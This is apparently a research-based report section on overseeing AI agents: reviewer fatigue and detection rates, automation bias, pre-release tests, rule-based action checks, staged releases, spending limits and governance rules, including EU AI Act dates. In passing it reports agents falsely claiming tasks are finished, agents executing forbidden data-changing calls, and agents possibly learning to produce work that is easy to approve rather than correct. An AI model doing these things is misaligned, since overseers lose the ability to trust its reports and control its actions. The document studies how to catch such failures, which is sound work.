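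Reviewing the code was the hard part for the developers, because they hadn't written it and felt they had to reread all of it after every correction. Some therefore took a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer approved every line of code that other systems relied on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

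### How often people approve requests

The most detailed public figures on approvals are Anthropic's for Claude Code. Users accepted 93% of its permission requests according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The later article also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

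A perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests if 99 out of 100 are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Measuring their attention requires planting a request that they should refuse.

Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

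Anthropic used this result to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment on a project that wasn't theirs, and people guarding their own data would presumably do better. Some of the decline over a session may reflect which testers got that far, since those who click through everything reach the fiftieth request sooner. Even so, 13.6% is so low that an organisation would be unwise to rely on this kind of approval.

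Claude Code's users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those it presented for approval. Some of those users must have changed their minds rather than caught an error. But approving a plan is a single decision about work the user cares about, whereas permission requests come by the dozens or hundreds and concern technical commands. People seem to pay more attention when an agent rarely asks for their approval and the question is one they can judge.

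### Checking finished work

Reviewers of finished work have more time and context than someone clicking through requests, but they still miss many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this using a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

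In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

The second study compared three summaries of a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

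For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and compared it with the agent's ordinary log. Each participant checked four answers with each display, half of them wrong. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with each display. The new display helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the log.

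With only 24 wrong answers per display, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The rate in everyday work may well be lower, because participants had about five minutes per answer and free use of a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and silent errors in an experiment with 36 people. They worked with a coding agent whose code was correct, failed the automatic checks, or passed them despite containing a defect. Participants readily found the fault when a check failed. They felt highly confident but often missed the silent defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect or misread the evidence when they had it.

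Agents have the same weakness, since they handle failed tool calls much better than stale data. A human reviewer who sees only what the agent saw will therefore tend to miss the same errors. Incident records are consistent with this. Among less autonomous systems, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* traces 114 of 152 undetected errors to output that looked just like a correct result. In a more autonomous case, an agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

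### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known medical experiment on it, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, just as an agent that is usually right gives its reviewers a reason to trust it.

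Newer experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They switched their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these cases they corrected a mistake, and in 38 (about 7% of all assessments) they abandoned a correct answer. When the AI was wrong, it misled experts more than 7% of the time, because the 560 assessments also include cases in which it was right. Time pressure didn't make switches to a wrong answer more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

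*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Discounting correct advice also costs money, because a reviewer who rejects good work wastes time and may replace it with something worse.

Part of the difference may come from when people saw the machine's answer. In both newer experiments, they gave their own answer first. A person reviewing an agent's work usually starts with the agent's answer.

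How many errors reviewers catch also depends on effort and stakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers with little stake in the task. The effect was weak or absent where experts worked in their own field, although the radiologists are a clear exception. So an organisation should probably have people who know the work review the results, and make it as easy to correct a result as to accept it.

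### Do agents wear out their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that these failures will get worse with use. They build on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get in the skills they need when it fails. An agent also produces more material than anyone can read, and repeated approvals dull reviewers' attention. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve instead of correct.

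This is a position paper, and some of its claims have stronger evidence than others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue within a session. The claim that overseers lose their skills over months or years rests largely on evidence from older kinds of automation, early studies of people writing with chatbots, and developers' own accounts.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They also consider better displays necessary but not enough to solve the problem. The browser study supports this view, since its improved display raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors.

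A stronger reply is that people shouldn't review commands at all. Anthropic's automated check, which isn't subject to fatigue, blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the company's testers saw. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so adding the testers to the check would have raised detection to only 89.6%.

This is convincing for routine permission requests but doesn't apply to every decision. The planted commands were clearly dangerous from their text alone, but an order at an outdated price looks normal, so checking the order alone can't reveal the problem. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and some laws require human oversight for certain uses.

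The two sides agree more than they seem to, because Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks to handle whatever doesn't need judgement. For the rest, they suggest that reviewers assess related actions as a finished batch instead of one by one, record their own view before they see the agent's, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. They propose combining these measures but don't test the combination.

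### Reviewing everything or only the riskiest cases

An organisation with too few reviewers has to choose between a quick look at everything and a careful look at part of it. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and 60 of them are wrong. The detection rates in this comparison are assumptions:

| Policy | Hours a day | Errors in reviewed cases | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
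| All 2,000 cases, 2 minutes each, 70% caught | 67 | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Riskiest 400, 4 minutes each, 85% caught, if they hold 80% of errors | 27 | 48 | 41 | 19 |
| The same 400 reviews, if the selection is no better than chance | 27 | 12 | 10 | 50 |

Reviewing only the riskiest cases leaves almost the same number of errors as reviewing every case and takes 40% of the work, provided the organisation can tell which cases are risky. If it can't, most errors never reach a reviewer. The result of reviewing every case depends more on the detection rate. At the 54% rate from the browser study, 28 errors would remain, and at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's experiment, 52 would.

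Selecting cases for human review by the agent's own confidence works badly for silent errors. Confidence reflects how well an answer fits the information the agent has, even when that information includes a stale price. Besanson's models expressed doubt no more often about defective records than about correct ones.

An agent's stated confidence is a weak guide even to errors in general. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well it separated correct answers from wrong ones in 16 agent systems. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

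If confidence followed bell curves of the same width for right and wrong decisions, the 400 least confident decisions would contain between 26% and 46% of the errors. Careful review of those 400 would leave 36 to 47 errors a day. Getting 80% of the errors into the 400 would require an AUROC of about 0.89.

Better signals for silent errors have to come from outside the agent. The manufacturer could select orders for review that have an old price, a new supplier, an unusually large total, or conflicting data in two systems. It should also review a random sample of the remaining orders, because otherwise it would never learn what the selection misses. Five daily samples of 100 orders, each drawn from that day's 1,600 unselected orders, would together contain about four errors if the selection worked as planned and about 15 if it were no better than random selection.

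### READY: choosing how much to review

Chatrath and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services for AI. Their framework, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), looks for the cheapest review policy that makes the agent and its reviewers reliable enough together. They tested it on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence level. Answers above a chosen confidence threshold stood, and the rest went to a reviewer. The combined reliability is:

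reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Claude Sonnet 5 kept 70.4% of its answers, of which about 84% were right. If h is 90%, the combined reliability is 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86%.

The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above the 76% target to allow for luck, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its result in that second half still met the target.

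| System | Correct without review | Share sent to review | Lowest h that would still qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1% | 32.5% | 74.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.5% | 44.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 75.2% |
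| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | did not qualify |

The other five systems needed review for 37% to 49% of cases. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold between them met the target, so every case went to a reviewer. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% with very little review, but the lower end of the estimate was 72.5%.

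Small differences in the table mean little. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC but needed far more review than MiniMax-M3, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. The study covers only one kind of work, in which the reviewer acts after the agent has finished and before anything irreversible happens. Its main comparison treats all errors as equally serious. The 76% target is also low for most business processes. For targets of 85% or more, every system had to send over 90% of cases to review, though largely because of the five-point margin and the assumed 90% reviewer success rate.

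That 90% is the weakest part of the study, because nobody reviewed the cases. The experiments with real people give some idea of how accurate reviewers might be. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, it was right on a little under half of those it sent to review. If reviewers always knew the correct answer when they caught an error, catching 54% of the errors would bring h to about 75%, which is enough to qualify, but catching only 13.6% would bring it to about 53%, which is too low.

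An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the work they check, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and removing them before they take effect. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 60% and 78%. The planted errors should include silent ones, such as an outdated price in a normal-looking order, or the measured rate will be too high.

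## Which automated checks and staged releases catch errors?

Automated checks can cover every action an agent takes, while human reviewers can only read some of them. An organisation can run some checks before it releases an agent, add others as it hands over real work, and keep the rest running every day. All of these checks miss some kinds of errors and raise some false alarms.

### Tests before release

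A test before release gives the agent an invented task in a copy of the real systems. For the purchasing agent, a tester could set the price of a bearing at €4.70, ask for 240 of them, and check whether the agent requests the finance manager's approval for the €1,128 order. The tester first has to know which rules to test. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTest*, use a language model to find them:

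1. The model collects rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and adds rules that such a business would normally have.
2. It rewrites each rule as one or more specifications with three parts. For example: *given* an order above €1,000, *when* a planner asks for it, *then* the agent must get approval first.
3. A program creates database records that fit the "given" part. Another model plays the user, often an awkward one who agrees to a change before hearing the details.
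4. Fixed rules check the agent's tool calls and database changes, and a model judges whatever depends on wording, such as whether the user really agreed.

Quan and colleagues tried this on the customer-service agents of τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates an airline, a shop and a phone company. They obtained 551 specifications and could build tests for 504. The agents broke 89 of them when they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 on Qwen-3.8-Flash. Three existing test methods together found 26 and 49 violations, respectively. About half of the DeepSeek violations concerned unwritten rules, such as the rule that customers may change only their own bookings.

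These numbers aren't failure rates for everyday work. The DeepSeek agents broke only six specifications when the simulated user made plain, cooperative requests. The other violations appeared when the simulated user was awkward. About 60% of the faulty runs left no visible trace in the final database, so a tester who checks only the end result would miss them.

Two researchers confirmed 161 of the 195 violations that AgenTest reported with DeepSeek. Half of the reports from plain requests were false alarms, because there were few real faults to find. AgenTest apparently missed only two violations in the 1,512 runs it judged. But it tests one rule at a time, and the older methods found 20 faults with DeepSeek that it didn't, mostly in long conversations with several goals. Also, 12% of its specifications were wrong.

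AgenTest might infer that the manufacturer requires approval for large orders, but it couldn't infer the €1,000 limit from documents that don't mention it. The two models also broke different rules, so a company should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

### What a trial can prove

In shadow mode, the agent handles real requests, but its orders go to a file instead of to suppliers. The manufacturer can compare these orders with the buyer's. If the agent records a price of €4.10 and the buyer pays €4.70, the difference exposes the agent's outdated price, even if nobody thought to test for it.

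Suppose the agent gets 100 orders right in a row. If its true error rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The trial therefore rules out error rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but at 2,000 orders a day, a 3% error rate would still mean 60 wrong orders daily. After n correct orders in a row, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct orders.

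This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 100 orders come from five days and all orders on a given day share one price file, the trial has tested only five price files. Finding no faults in five files is consistent with up to 45% of files being faulty. Because the trial may miss a rare error with a shared cause, the manufacturer can deliberately give the agent an old price file to test how it responds.

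A trial also can't show what would happen after the agent's orders go out. No supplier rejects them, no hidden workflow reacts to them, and stock levels reflect the buyer's orders instead.

### Release to a small share of cases

The next step is to let the agent place a small share of real orders. At 5%, it would place 100 of the 2,000 daily orders. If a fault makes all of them wrong and each error costs €50, the loss is €5,000 a day instead of €100,000.

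The small share also makes rare faults slower to find. A fault that affects 1% of orders has a 37% chance of causing no errors among 100 orders, and a 5% chance among 300. The manufacturer should therefore keep the share at 5% for at least three days, and somebody has to check all 300 orders.

The orders given to the agent should be a random sample, because an agent that handles only the simplest ones will look better than it is. The buyer's other orders from the same days then provide a fair comparison. Some problems, such as a full warehouse or an exhausted credit line, appear only at full volume, so the agent's share of orders should rise in steps.

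### Fixed rules at each action

Once the agent is working, a program between the model and its tools can check each action before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a simple language for writing the rules that these checks apply. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For the purchasing agent, the event is an attempt to place an order, the condition is a total above €1,000, and the response is to ask the finance manager. Evaluating the conditions took about three milliseconds in runs that lasted 25 seconds on average.

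The rules stopped every dangerous household task in one test, but agents also completed slightly fewer of the safe tasks. In a test with risky programming requests, the rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless. The researchers had written the rules from the test's own list of risks, so the rules would probably miss unfamiliar risks more often. Rules written by a language model were less reliable. One banned all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant.

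Newer experiments on τ²-bench show that blocking a forbidden action can help an agent finish its task, because the agent can then correct itself. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four rules to the airline's booking system, which otherwise accepted any well-formed request. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a larger rule set on three leading models from late 2025 and early 2026. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote 45 rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tested five Qwen models.

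| Test | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, airline, GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, shop | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Sankar and colleagues, airline, shop and phone company | 72.7% | 70.9% |
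| Wang and colleagues, safe household tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |

The gains are largest at the airline. At the shop, the tools already reject many forbidden requests, so extra rules add little. The evidence for gains comes from a single benchmark, and Reddy and colleagues tested their rules on the same tasks they had developed them for. The rules added little overhead in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, with increases of less than 7% in the median running time and less than 4% in the average cost.

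In Sankar and colleagues' unguarded runs, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. When a program enforced the rules, they carried out none. If the program told the agent which rule it had broken and how to fix the problem, the drop in completed tasks was small and could be due to chance. Refusing without an explanation lowered success to 68.9%, a clear loss. Even with an explanation, agents later completed only 9% of the refused actions properly, though some of those actions should never have happened.

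### Rules that block good work

Rules can vary widely in how accurately they block errors. Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked action with the benchmark's correct solution. All 161 actions blocked by their cancellation rule were wrong, but 40 of the 42 blocked by their baggage rule were correct. Removing the baggage rule from a five-rule set raised the success rate by three points. An organisation should therefore review a sample of the actions each rule blocks, and repair or remove the bad rules.

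Even a good check can block more correct actions than wrong ones if errors are rare. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks computer commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. At those rates, a check on 2,000 orders with 60 errors would catch about 57 of the errors but also stop 194 correct orders. The program's simplest parts, which check a command's syntax and whether the named program exists, caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. An organisation can let checks like these block actions automatically and send less certain cases to a person.

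Rules that are too broad can also make an agent much less useful. When Sankar and colleagues let agents read but not change data on another benchmark, the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53% to 13%.

Designers also have to decide whether an action should proceed when the rule that checks it fails, for example because the approval system is offline. Reddy and colleagues let the action proceed, while Sankar and colleagues block it. Blocking is safer for payments and large orders, where a delay usually does less harm than a mistake.

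A correct rule can still approve a wrong order if the data is wrong, so the €1,000 rule works only if another check confirms how old the price is.

### A second model as reviewer

A second language model can check things that are hard to write as a fixed rule, such as whether a planner's email asks for more bearings. The manufacturer could give it the email and the proposed order, and let it approve or reject the order. This adds at least one model call per order.

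Models used to review agents' work miss many errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that wrongly report a task as finished. Detectors trained on earlier runs found four to eight times as many of these false reports as the best model reviewer, for the same amount of human review. The model reviewers tended to accept the agent's confident closing message, so a reviewer should check the database as well as the agent's account.

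Automated checks also raise false alarms. In a small test in *HelpMeOut* (2026), with 60 runs of household tasks, models that reasoned at length raised their first alarm at the right step in 42% to 50% of faulty runs, but also raised alarms in 30% to 77% of correct runs. Most models that didn't reason at length rarely raised any alarm. *E-valuator* (2025) offers a statistical method for keeping false alarms below a chosen limit, although a stricter limit generally lets more errors through.

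Using a different model for the review helps only partly. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models. On one set of tests in that study, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The bigger problem is that the agent and the reviewer often read the same records. Suppose 40 of the 60 wrong orders have an outdated price and the other 20 have visible mistakes. A reviewer that catches 70% of visible mistakes but has only the old price will find 14 of the 60. It would catch more with data the agent didn't have, such as the supplier's current price list.

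### Passing on uncertainty

Reviewers could also concentrate on doubtful cases if each part of the system passed on its uncertainty with its output. Suppose a forecasting agent predicts that the factory will use 90 bearings a week, with 80% confidence that the figure is close enough. Given that uncertainty, the ordering agent could order fewer bearings, ask the buyer, or send the order for review.

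In their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe three ways this goes wrong. The first, which they call semantic drift, is that the meaning changes along the way, as when a summary turns "80% confident" into "reliable".

In object drift, an agent applies the number to something else. The ordering agent might treat the 80% as confidence in the whole order, although the forecasting agent never looked at the price. If the price is right 70% of the time, independently of the forecast, both are right only 56% of the time.

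Role mismatch means using a number for a decision it can't support. The forecasting agent's score may be good enough to decide which forecasts a person should look at first, but not which orders can skip review.

The agents can reduce these problems by passing the number along with what it refers to, where it came from and what it is suitable for. The receiving system needs fields for this information, and Xia and colleagues note that detailed statements are harder to pass between components than a single score. Their survey doesn't measure how often each failure happens. No format helps if the first agent detects no uncertainty, which is usually the case with a stale price.

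### Alerts on totals and automatic stops

Some errors are easier to see in totals than in single orders. The manufacturer can alert someone when a day's spending is far outside the normal range. Suppose spending averages €1 million a day with a standard deviation of €50,000. If the agent orders 2,400 bearings instead of 240, it spends an extra €10,152, which is too small to trigger the alert. But the order is ten times the usual size for that part, so an alert on each part's total would catch it.

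More alerts also mean more false alarms. If totals follow a bell curve, an alert set at three standard deviations goes off by chance about once a year. With one such alert for each of 200 parts, there would be a false alarm roughly every two days. The manufacturer could add a few comparisons aimed at known problems, such as checking invoices against orders. The first invoice at €4.70 would then reveal that the €4.10 price is outdated, because the invoiced price is 15% higher.

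An alert works only if somebody responds, so limits on the riskiest actions should stop the agent automatically. Suppose the manufacturer normally spends €100,000 an hour over a ten-hour day, and a fault doubles every order. A daily limit of €1.2 million stops the agent after six hours, when it has overspent by €600,000. An hourly limit of €150,000 stops it after 45 minutes, when it has overspent by €75,000. But hourly spending varies more than daily spending, so the hourly limit will also stop more legitimate work. The buyer needs a way to place urgent orders while the agent is stopped.

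The limit should cover all agents together, since agents can each stay within their own allowance and still exceed the total. It also has to count orders whose outcome is unknown. If the supplier's system doesn't reply, an agent may send the same order again and buy the bearings twice. To prevent this, the program by Sankar and colleagues records each action before sending it, counts unanswered actions towards the limit and doesn't repeat them automatically.

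### How many workflows include checks?

Many people build automations from public templates, most of which contain few checks. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 templates that use a language model on n8n, a platform for connecting apps and models into workflows. Of these, 1,829 (30%) had some platform-level error handling.

To check whether each error-handling setting was related to the model's output, the researchers traced the workflow backwards from the setting until they reached a language model, another tool or another error handler. They reached a model first in only 684 templates (11% of the total).

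Even in those templates, the settings may not catch a wrong answer. The most common ones let the workflow continue after an error, retry a failed step or always pass on some output. They do nothing when a model returns an outdated price, because the platform can't detect that as a failure. Continuing after an error can even hide an error that would otherwise be visible. Only 167 templates (3%) had a detectable human approval step between the model and an outside action such as sending an email. In 1,592 (27%), the model's output could reach such an action without any detected check.

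Public templates are a poor guide to how companies run their workflows. Many are tutorials or demonstrations that may be deliberately simple. A company that copies one may add its own error handling, or rely on checks in its accounting system that the template doesn't show. The files also don't record how often the model made mistakes or whether the error handling worked. The 11% figure therefore describes what users start with when they copy a template, and could be well above or below the share in production.

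## What do governance rules add, and is there evidence that they work?

Automated checks need upkeep. Somebody has to rerun the tests when the model changes, review a sample of blocked orders, and update the checks when the company raises its approval limit. Governance rules give particular people these jobs and the authority to do them.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent without such rules. To save time, a team lets the agent use an existing service account (a login meant for software) with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority, contracts renewed at outdated prices, and changed supplier bank details. Nobody is responsible for the agent, and investigators have to piece together its actions from chat records and tool logs.

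### Eight measures and what they depend on

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Technical control it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Register of agents | Nobody knows which agents are running | A central system that issues all credentials, so an unregistered agent can't log in |
| Named owner | Alerts and failed checks reach nobody | Alerts sent to the owner, and a switch that lets her stop the agent |
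| Separate identity | Logs don't distinguish the agent's actions from a person's | A unique credential for each agent |
| Approval of changes | A new model breaks a rule that the old one followed | Version records, and tests that run before each release |
| Review of permissions | An agent keeps access it no longer needs | A list of what each credential can do, with expiry dates |
| Activity logs | Nobody can reconstruct or reverse a wrong action | Storage that the agent can't alter |
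| Incident reports | The same fault recurs elsewhere | Preserved logs, and a way to find other affected actions |
| Rule for withdrawal | An abandoned agent keeps acting | Credentials that an administrator can cancel at once |

A governance measure may change nothing in practice without the technical control needed to enforce it. For example, the manufacturer could list its purchasing agent in a register but still let it work through the buyer's login. The ordering system would then record the agent's orders under her name, and cancelling the agent's access would lock her out too.

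The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives the most detailed advice on identity. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Logs should show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user, and users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. IMDA concedes that current identity systems don't work well when one agent serves several people with different permissions, or creates other agents.

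Responsibility for agents often has to be divided. In one of IMDA's case studies, the accounting firm PwC Singapore uses agents to draft reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for whether the agents are suitable and properly supervised, a risk team advises on controls, and the developers watch for changes in the underlying models.

### Which rules are binding?

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for organisations that use AI, but the most demanding ones don't apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the rules for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products already covered by EU safety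 law from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that orders machine parts.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately.

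The data duty doesn't mention age or accuracy, so it is unclear whether it would cover a value that was correct last year. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, because a company that audits its agents once a year and deletes logs after six months will have lost half of the year's records.

Systems already in use get further relief. If an employer starts using a recruitment agent before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only after a significant change to the agent's design. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

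Some of the Act's other duties already apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rules on informing users and marking AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of existing content-generating systems had until 2 December to add the marking. All organisations that provide or deploy AI must also take measures to support their staff's knowledge of it, a duty the July amendment softened.

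One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider that follows standards published in the EU's Official Journal will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties.

International standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) specifies a management system for AI, with assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections. A certificate shows that an organisation runs such a system, but it alone doesn't prove that a particular agent makes few errors or that the organisation complies with the AI Act. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its quality characteristics include how current the data are, but a company still has to decide how old a supplier's price may be.

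Singapore's framework is also voluntary. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out how existing identity standards should apply to agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on this. The project would examine how to trace an agent's action to the agent's own identity and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In October, NIST published a blog post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

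Another October document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), lists ten voluntary practices, including preserving evidence, notifying affected parties, and checking containment before restarting an agent. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also suit deployers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also urged isolated environments, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

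### What the maturity surveys measure

The most widely quoted figure on agent governance comes from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), in which 21% of respondents said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. The respondents rated their own companies, and Deloitte sells advice on AI governance.

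The figure doesn't show what share of companies using agents lack mature governance. Only 23% of the companies used agents even moderately at the time, and a company that hardly uses agents has little reason to develop mature rules for them. The share of these users with mature governance could be anywhere from zero to 91%, depending on how many of the companies with mature governance were among them. In Singapore, 14% reported mature governance, and the same share was already deploying agents, according to Tech Edition's *Deloitte report highlights rapid growth of agentic and physical AI in Singapore*.

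One executive interviewed by Deloitte discovered that their organisation had no clear inventory of its active AI tools and models. Sharma (2026), in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, similarly argues that few companies know how many agents can reach their financial systems. He is a partner at EY, another consulting firm, and gives no data for this claim.

Deloitte also writes that companies gain significantly more value from AI when senior leaders actively shape its governance. But this correlation could arise even if governance had no effect. Suppose 100 companies are well run and 300 are badly run, and that 60% of the well-run companies and 10% of the badly run ones have mature governance. Suppose also that AI projects succeed at half of the well-run companies and a fifth of the badly run ones, with or without mature governance. Projects would then succeed at 40% of the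 companies with mature governance and about 24% of those without it.

| | Companies | Successful companies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mature governance | 90 | 36 | 40% |
| Without mature governance | 310 | 74 | 24% |

Governance appears to raise the success rate by 16 percentage points here, even though it has no effect. Success could also lead to governance, because a company whose first agents succeed has more money and more reason to build a governance team. And an executive who thinks well of the company's AI work may rate both its governance and its value highly.

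### Evidence from hospitals and software teams

Medicine has tested a similar kind of rule. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals introduced a checklist for surgical teams. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the improvement.

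Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a much smaller effect in a larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, which compared results at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted the checklists. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and both changes could be due to chance. Most hospitals reported very high use of the checklist, but staff in some may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. The Ontario hospitals also had fewer complications to prevent.

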